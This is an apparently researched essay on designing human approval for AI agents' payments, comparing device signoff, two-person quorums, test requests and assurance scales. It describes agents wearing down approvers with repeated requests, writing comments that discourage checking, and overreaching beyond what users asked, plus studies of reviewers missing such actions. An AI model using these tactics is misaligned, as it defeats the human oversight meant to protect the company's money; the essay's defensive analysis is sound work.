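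An agent can also wear down an approver by asking again. In Schrock's scheme, a refusal permanently ends one request, but the agent could keep opening new ones for the same wire until Chen approves one by mistake. The approval service should recognise repeats by the payment's details and hold them until somebody has dealt with the first refusal.

A subtler difficulty is that the agent's explanation can discourage checking. Schrock lets the agent state why it is asking for approval, using one of six fixed reasons and an optional comment of up to 280 characters. A comment such as "new beneficiary" shows Chen what to check, but "treasury has already confirmed this account" gives Chen a reason not to check, and it may be false.

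Anthropic removes the agent's messages before its automated reviewer judges an action, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer was worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted when it could read the agent's messages and tool outputs. That result is about a language model. For people, Hossain and colleagues cite research in which explanations increased overreliance unless they made the conclusion easier to verify.

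Removing every explanation would leave Chen with less information for the decision. A reasonable compromise is to show the facts from the payment service's records first, then the agent's comment, clearly labelled as unverified. The agent should point to evidence, such as the page of the contract that gives the account number, and Chen should be able to open that evidence from a source the agent can't edit.

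### Threats and legal consent

A fingerprint check works just as well when someone is threatening the approver. WebAuthn has no flag for duress, so the signature would look like any other. The threat may also be quite ordinary. Without breaking into anything, a finance director could tell Chen to approve the wire by five o'clock or look for another job.

A quorum makes coercion harder if the second approver is out of the attacker's reach and feels able to refuse. It helps less if both approvers report to the director who is applying the pressure. A delay before a large payment goes out gives Chen time to get help. Some burglar alarms accept a second code that appears to turn the alarm off but silently calls for assistance, and an approval app could similarly accept the request but hold the money. But an attacker who knew about the feature might demand the normal PIN or wait with Chen until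 the payment arrived. These precautions are sensible, but there is little evidence on how well they would work for approvals.

Signing and consenting are also different in law, and Schrock doesn't claim otherwise. Many legal systems generally hold people to documents they signed without reading, but allow challenges based on fraud or duress. A court could therefore accept that Chen's key signed the wire and still have to decide whether somebody deceived or threatened Chen.

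Similarly, under Article 72 of the EU's current Payment Services Directive, a bank's record that someone used a payment instrument isn't necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorised the payment. Because the money in the example belongs to the company, a dispute may depend on whether Chen had authority to bind the company as well as on what Chen believed. The company and its bank can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in advance what counts as authorisation and who bears the loss if an approval screen shows false information.

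### Do fewer prompts help?

The evidence on habituation suggests that companies should show fewer prompts, but how they remove them matters. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

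One group approved every action individually, and another used an automated reviewer. The remaining 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than individual approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan found no reliable saving in total time after counting the time people spent setting the rules.

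People mostly put off deciding, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, people approved 133 when the agent asked, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The three arrangements differed in several ways, so the study doesn't prove that fewer prompts made people less careful, but it does show that a lower prompt count is a poor measure of safety.

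A company could instead let software handle routine requests and send people only the important ones. In Anthropic's test, its automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw, while the testers blocked 13.6%. An earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. Anthropic said that version was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

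For payments, this supports combining the example policy's limits with an automated reviewer that can reject requests but can't approve them in Chen's place. The remaining prompts should be rare enough for Chen to spend a few minutes on each.

People may also pay more attention to a larger decision. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably reflected a preference for a different approach rather than concern about safety, but they still suggest that people don't automatically accept everything an agent proposes. People might review a weekly payment plan with totals and payees more carefully than 50 separate prompts. Any later change to the plan would need a new approval.

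### Waiting periods, refusals and test requests

A minimum review time would disable the "approve" button for, say, 30 seconds, though Chen could spend that time reading email. The evidence that such a delay would help is indirect. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people with more information took longer and approved fewer unsafe requests, but people using the best-performing screen were quicker than those using the plain log, so useful information seems to matter more than time alone.

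A waiting period would slow down routine work, so it makes more sense to reserve it for rare, irreversible actions, where it also gives other people a chance to object. The company can still track review times without enforcing a minimum, though a two-minute review time proves only that the page was open for two minutes.

Signed refusals make it harder for anyone to hide that an approver objected. But a low refusal rate, like a high acceptance rate, may mean either that the approver is careless or that nearly all the requests are good.

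Test requests can distinguish between those explanations. The company occasionally sends an approver a request that should be refused, such as a supplier payment with the wrong account number, and records the decision. Anthropic's experiment shows that this can reveal failures that ordinary approval logs would miss. CertiK similarly recommends regular phishing simulations for people who sign cryptocurrency transactions. Neither source shows that repeated tests make approvers better at catching real fraud, so there is a stronger case for using them to measure approvers than to train them.

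A test should use a realistic action and the normal signing process, but the payment service must be unable to carry out the action. The company could put the test account on the service's block list beforehand. Changing only the text on the screen, as Anthropic did, would be a bad choice for device signoff because it would deliberately make what approvers see differ from what they sign, and they need to be able to trust that the two match.

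A few successful tests are weak evidence that an approver is reliable. Someone who misses 10% of bad requests will still catch 20 in a row about 12% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that an approver misses fewer than 5%, a company would need 59 correct refusals without a mistake, which would take more than a year of weekly tests. Even that result would apply only to frauds resembling the tests. A few tests can be enough to reveal a serious problem, though. If Chen approves three of the first five test requests with wrong account numbers, the company already has good reason to change the screen, the workload or the approver.

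## Device signoff and the two-person rule compared as evidence

Device signoff makes it harder for anyone else to use Jordan Chen's key, while a second approver helps when Chen is careless, dishonest or under threat. These effects are easier to separate by comparing four arrangements: one software approval, one device signoff, two software approvals and two device signoffs.

In this comparison, each software approver has their own signing key on their own computer, which is the strongest kind of software approval. Two approvals clicked in the same workflow tool would be weaker evidence.

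### What each arrangement stops

In the table, "stops" means the failure isn't enough on its own to release a bad payment. "Harder" means it may be enough with extra effort or luck.

| What goes wrong | One software | One device | Two software | Two devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware on one approver's computer | No effect | Harder | Stops | Stops |
| Malware on both approvers' computers | No effect | Harder | No effect | Harder |
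| Theft of one approver's laptop, phone or security key | No effect | Harder | Stops | Stops |
| One dishonest approver | No effect | No effect | Harder | Stops |
| One coerced approver | No effect | No effect | Harder | Stops |
| One approver's honest mistake | No effect | No effect | Harder | Harder |
| False display shown to everyone | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Fraudulent enrolment | No effect | No effect | Harder | Harder |
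| Collusion between two approvers | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Moving a single approver from software to a device improves three of the nine rows, all of them about malware or theft. Adding a second software approver improves six. The events in the rows aren't equally likely, so this count doesn't show which change prevents more losses.

Malware on both computers is the only row where one device signoff does better than two software approvals. Both computers could be infected if the approvers install the same malicious update, or if an intruder takes over the system the company uses to manage its laptops. The malware can then sign with both software keys without the owners doing anything, but a device signs only when somebody touches it. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) describes such a touch as a defence against malware that uses someone's computer to log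 an attacker in without the owner's knowledge. The entry is still only "harder", because malware can wait for a genuine signoff and change what the approver sees.

Device signoff makes a quorum more effective against a dishonest approver, but it doesn't help if that person's approval is enough on its own. If the treasurer goes to lunch and leaves a laptop unlocked, Chen may be able to supply both software approvals. With device signoff, Chen would also need the treasurer's phone and PIN or fingerprint, and so would a criminal who is threatening Chen.

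Better hardware can also make the record of a coerced approval more misleading. If Chen clicked to approve an action under threat, most people would rightly treat the click as weak evidence of consent. A fingerprint-protected signature made under the same threat would look much more convincing, even though Chen consented no more than before.

A second approver makes an honest mistake less likely to get through but doesn't rule it out, because whatever misled Chen may also mislead the treasurer. This happened with the three approvers at Citibank. A false display can fool every approver at once, as it did at Radiant and Bybit. Schrock therefore requires that, for payments above a threshold the company sets, the approver see the amount and beneficiary on a second display that the operator of the approval service didn't create.

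Device attestation does not prevent fraudulent enrolment, because an attacker can enrol a key under Chen's name using a genuine phone, and the attestation will correctly describe that phone. A two-person quorum forces the attacker to create two false entries, which may take little extra work for someone who already controls the directory.

No arrangement with two approvers can stop them from colluding. But a quorum leaves a signature from each approver, which may deter people who expect an investigation. Schrock claims no more than this, and forbids software makers from describing a quorum as collusion-proof.

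### A model of one bad request

Some rough numbers help to show how much each change might matter. Suppose somebody submits one bad request. An approval fails if someone misuses the approver's key, or if the approver carelessly agrees. Let k be the probability of misuse and c the probability of carelessness:

P(one approval fails) = 1 − (1 − k) × (1 − c)

Suppose k is 1% for a software key and 0.1% for a device key, and c is 2% for everyone. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for payment approvals. A single software approval then fails 2.98% of the time, and a single device signoff fails 2.10% of the time. The device prevents nine-tenths of the key misuse but doesn't reduce carelessness, so the failure rate falls by only about 30%.

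If failures are independent, the chance that two approvals both fail is the square of these probabilities, or 0.09% for two software approvals and 0.04% for two devices. Hardware appears to roughly halve the risk, but only under the assumption that two people never make the same mistake for the same reason.

Now suppose, as in the earlier quorum calculation, that 30% of carelessness has a common cause. The shared part is then 0.6%, which leaves each person with a 1.4% chance of a separate mistake. Let q be the probability that one approval fails for a separate reason, either key misuse or a separate mistake. Then

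P(both fail) = 0.006 + 0.994 × q²

For software approval, q is about 2.39%, and both approvals fail 0.66% of the time. For device signoff, q is about 1.50%, and both fail 0.62% of the time. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared mistakes, so better hardware makes little difference to how many bad payments get through.

The table below changes the assumptions one at a time, with each row building on the row above it:

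| Assumptions | One software | One device | Two software | Two devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | 2.98% | 2.10% | 0.09% | 0.04% |
| 30% of carelessness shared | 2.98% | 2.10% | 0.66% | 0.62% |
| Any misuse of software keys affects both | 2.98% | 2.10% | 1.61% | 0.62% |
| Carelessness falls from 2% to 0.1% | 1.10% | 0.20% | 1.03% | 0.03% |
| Carelessness rises to 20% | 20.8% | 20.1% | 8.8% | 7.9% |

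Malware that always reaches both software keys raises the failure rate for two software approvals from 0.66% to 1.61%. Two software approvals still fail less often than one device signoff, because carelessness is a bigger problem than key misuse in this example. One device signoff becomes the better option if the chance that both software keys are misused exceeds about 1.5%.

It also reverses when the approvers are very careful. With carelessness at 0.1%, one device signoff fails 0.20% of the time and two software approvals fail 1.03% of the time. Careful approvers make few mistakes, so malware causes most of the failures, and the second software key gives no protection against it. At 20% carelessness, the choice of hardware hardly matters. The test in which paid testers approved about 86% of dangerous commands suggests carelessness could be higher still when people face many prompts.

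The model leaves out false displays. If a false display fooled every approver 0.5% of the time, the failure rate for two devices in the second row would rise from 0.62% to about 1.1%. A company that already has two device signoffs would therefore gain more from fixing the display than from buying better keys.

### Fewer bad payments or better evidence

In the model, using hardware also makes a signature stronger evidence of who signed. Suppose a bad payment goes out with Chen's valid signature, and Chen denies signing it. With one software approval, 2.98% of bad requests get through. This includes the 1% of all bad requests in which someone else misused the key, so someone other than Chen signed about 34% of the bad payments. With one device signoff, the share is about 5%.

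The device would therefore give an investigator much better evidence of whether Chen approved the wire, even though it prevented relatively few bad payments. If the two approvals fail independently, the treasurer's signature doesn't change the 34% chance that someone misused Chen's software key.

Sometimes an approval only needs to show that at least one person took part, for example when the main worry is an AI agent approving its own request. Two independent software keys are then better evidence than one device key, since the chance that someone misuses both is 0.01%, compared with 0.1% for the device key. But the device key is better if more than about 9% of software-key misuse affects both keys at once. Independence is a risky assumption here because an agent that can control one approver's computer may well be able to control another's.

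A company buys a security key once but pays for a second approver's time on every payment. At the earlier figure of $15 a check, a company that makes 2,000 large payments a year would spend $30,000 on second approvals. This helps justify the example policy, which requires a device from $10,000 and a second person only from $100,000. On the model's main assumptions, a second software approver would stop more bad payments than a device, but would cost more to use and leave weaker evidence of who approved.

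### Why the arrangements don't form one scale

Two of the four arrangements are easy to place. One software approval is the weakest, and two device signoffs are the strongest. The other two have no fixed order, as a comparison under two specific threats shows:

| What has already happened | One device signoff fails | Two software approvals fail |
|---|---|---|
| Malware controls both approvers' software keys | 2.1% | 100% |
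| Chen is dishonest | 100% | about 3% |

If these were the only threats, the better choice would depend on which was more common. The two would be equally good if malware accounted for about half of the cases. Without an estimate of that share, a company has no basis for calling either one stronger.

Mathematicians call this a partial order. Give each arrangement two numbers, one for its keys (1 for software, 2 for devices) and one for its people. Then

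(keys₁, people₁) ≥ (keys₂, people₂) if keys₁ ≥ keys₂ and people₁ ≥ people₂

Two device signoffs are (2, 2), which is at least as good as everything else in the comparison. One device signoff is (2, 1) and two software approvals are (1, 2). Each is better than the other on one number, so neither ranks higher.

The three-tier scheme avoids the problem by leaving (1, 2) off the scale. Its tiers run from (1, 1) to (2, 1) to (2, 2), and the tier calculation gives two software approvals the same grade as one. If a $12,000 payment requires at least device signoff, the payment service would accept Chen's signoff alone but refuse software approvals from both Chen and the treasurer. In the model with 30% shared carelessness, Chen's signoff has a failure rate of 2.10%, compared with 0.66% for the two software approvals.

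The scheme also undervalues mixed pairs. If Chen uses a device and the treasurer uses a software key, the model gives a failure rate of 0.64%, almost as low as with two devices. Malware that reaches every software key doesn't raise this rate much, because the attacker still needs Chen's device. Yet the pair gets the same tier as Chen's signoff alone. These errors are at least on the safe side, because they understate the evidence.

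### How US identity guidance gave up its single scale

The US government had a similar problem with online identity. *E-Authentication Guidance for Federal Agencies* (Bolten, 2003), a memorandum known as M-04-04, set out four levels of confidence in a user's identity: little or none, some, high and very high. Bolten was then director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies.

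Agencies chose a level by rating the harm that a mistaken identity could cause in six categories, including financial loss, personal safety and the release of sensitive information. They then took the lowest level that covered every category, so a service that needed level 1 in five categories and level 2 in one needed level 2 overall. This was a sensible way to set a requirement, and it works like the strictest-rule policy for payments.

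Bolten defined assurance as confidence both in the process for checking someone's identity before issuing a credential and in the claim that the person using the credential was the one who received it. An agency could do one of these well and the other badly, but a single level number couldn't show which. Bolten's guidance also excluded "intent to sign" from its scope, so even level 4 didn't measure consent.

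In 2017, a new edition of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* split the single level into three that agencies choose separately: one for checking someone's identity (IAL), one for authentication (AAL) and, where one organisation logs users in on behalf of another, one for the message that passes between them (FAL). Agencies could then require a strong login from someone whose real name they didn't need to know. Under the old scale, an agency that wanted the strong login also had to collect and protect identity documents. NIST (2025) has since replaced that edition but kept the separate levels.

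NIST later criticized the old level 2. At best, it combined a proper identity check with an account protected only by a password, so an agency would collect sensitive information and then guard it poorly. For authentication, the biggest difference between levels 1 and 2 was that the minimum password length rose from six characters to eight, which added negligible protection against modern computers.

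Human approval has the same weakness. A single grade based on Chen's security key would be high even if the company had hardly checked whose key it was.

NIST still uses ordered levels within each of the three categories, so meeting level 3 automatically meets levels 2 and 1. An ordered scale works well for one property at a time, but is harder to use when it has to cover several properties that can vary separately.

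### Vectors and named properties

A year after NIST's change, *Vectors of Trust* (Richer and Johansson, 2018) proposed a compact way to send several grades together. Unlike Schrock's drafts, it is an IETF proposed standard, RFC 8485. It describes a login by four components: P for identity proofing, C for how the user logged in, M for how the provider manages the credential, and A for how the provider protects the message about the login.

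A login might carry the value "P1.Cc.Cd.Aa". The two C values mean that both login methods applied. The missing M means that the provider makes no claim about credential management, and the recipient must not assume a default. The value must come with a web address that identifies the definitions in use, because "P1" may mean different things to different organisations.

Richer and Johansson give the example of an anonymous whistle-blower with a very strong credential. A single assurance level for the account would be low because nobody has checked the owner's identity. A vector can show the strong login and the missing identity check separately, and a newspaper receiving documents from the same source over several months would want to know both.

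They also warn that a recipient must not assume that "2" is better than "1", or that it meets all the requirements of "1", unless the definitions establish an order.

Schrock reached a similar position while revising the receipts draft. Revision 05 added the warning against reading its key classes as grades of assurance, and the current text advises that requirements shared between different systems should name properties a verifier can check. Its examples include whether a PIN or biometric check took place, whether the key is bound to a device, whether the approvers are different people, whether the initiator is excluded from approving, and whether the evidence is fresh.

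A requirement for Chen's wire could therefore read "two different approvers, neither of them the initiator, each using a device-held key with a PIN or biometric check, within 15 minutes". This is longer than "tier 3", but a bank unfamiliar with the tiers could apply it. It could also include properties that the tiers don't cover, such as evidence about the display.

The time each approver took could be another property. Schrock suggests recording when the service issued each request, when the approver first viewed it and when they approved it. A relying party may give less weight to an approval that came almost immediately after the first view. The approval service produces these times, so a relying party that doesn't trust the service shouldn't trust them either. The operator can sign the record, which would reveal later changes but wouldn't prove that the original times were true.

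### Four levels for agents on blockchains

Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, went in the other direction in January and proposed a single scale. The survey reviews 317 works on AI agents that handle cryptocurrency and defines four levels for such systems:

| Level | Main controls |
|---|---|
| L0 | The agent holds a private key and can sign anything |
| L1 | Rules on the blockchain limit its spending and the programs it may use |
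| L2 | A separate policy system checks each transaction, and a simulation runs before signing |
| L3 | Protected hardware or several separate parties produce the signature, and high-value actions need a quorum |

Each level includes all the controls below it. The scale is a reasonable checklist for limiting the damage a compromised agent can do, but unlike the three approval tiers, it grades the whole system. An L3 system needn't provide evidence that any human consented, because the transaction-signing key its hardware protects may belong to the agent, and its quorum may consist entirely of other agents.

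L3 also introduces hardware and the quorum together, so a system that has only one of them has no level of its own. One of Algithami's sample configurations, a trading agent, shows a related problem. Its signing key is split so that two of three parties must take part, which is an L3 feature, but to save time it doesn't require a simulation before each transaction. L2 requires that simulation, so the agent can't rank above L1, the same level as a system with only one key and a spending limit.

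Another sample configuration, for a more cautious agent, requires two of three signers: a hardware wallet, a share of a split key and a "human backup". The two machine-held keys could meet that threshold without the human, so a separate rule requires human approval for transactions above $5,000. That rule is better evidence of consent than the 2-of-3 threshold, but an L-number wouldn't show whether a system had it.

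### The case for a single ladder

A single ladder of tiers still has practical advantages. Richer and Johansson concede that one number is trivial to process and compare. Staff can remember three tiers, and an auditor can test each one. Four properties with three possible values each would give 81 combinations, and a programmer who mishandled one might not notice for years.

The ladder is also logically sound as long as every member of a quorum must use a device. Schrock's quorum check requires each approver to pass the device check separately and doesn't let the group share one signing session.

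A short grade is also useful in contracts. Schrock's draft on reliance agreements describes a signed statement of who will bear a loss if the evidence for an action meets agreed conditions. One condition can be a minimum class, such as "V" in the draft's example. The example also caps compensation at $250,000 per action, which would cover only about a tenth of Chen's wire.

Along with the letter, the agreement contains a hash of the detailed evidence policy, so neither party can later claim that a different policy applied. A bank and its customer can use the letter in conversation and the full policy in a dispute. The letters have no universal meaning, but this matters less because the hash identifies the rules that the two parties agreed on.

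This seems the best compromise for most companies. They can keep the three tiers for everyday use and write down which properties each one requires. When they deal with another organisation, they should send the list of properties instead of the tier number. If some staff can't use devices, the company can add an exception, such as accepting two software approvals for payments between $10,000 and $25,000 when the approvers' computers have separate administrators. The separate administrators matter because the exception depends on one intruder being unable to reach both keys.
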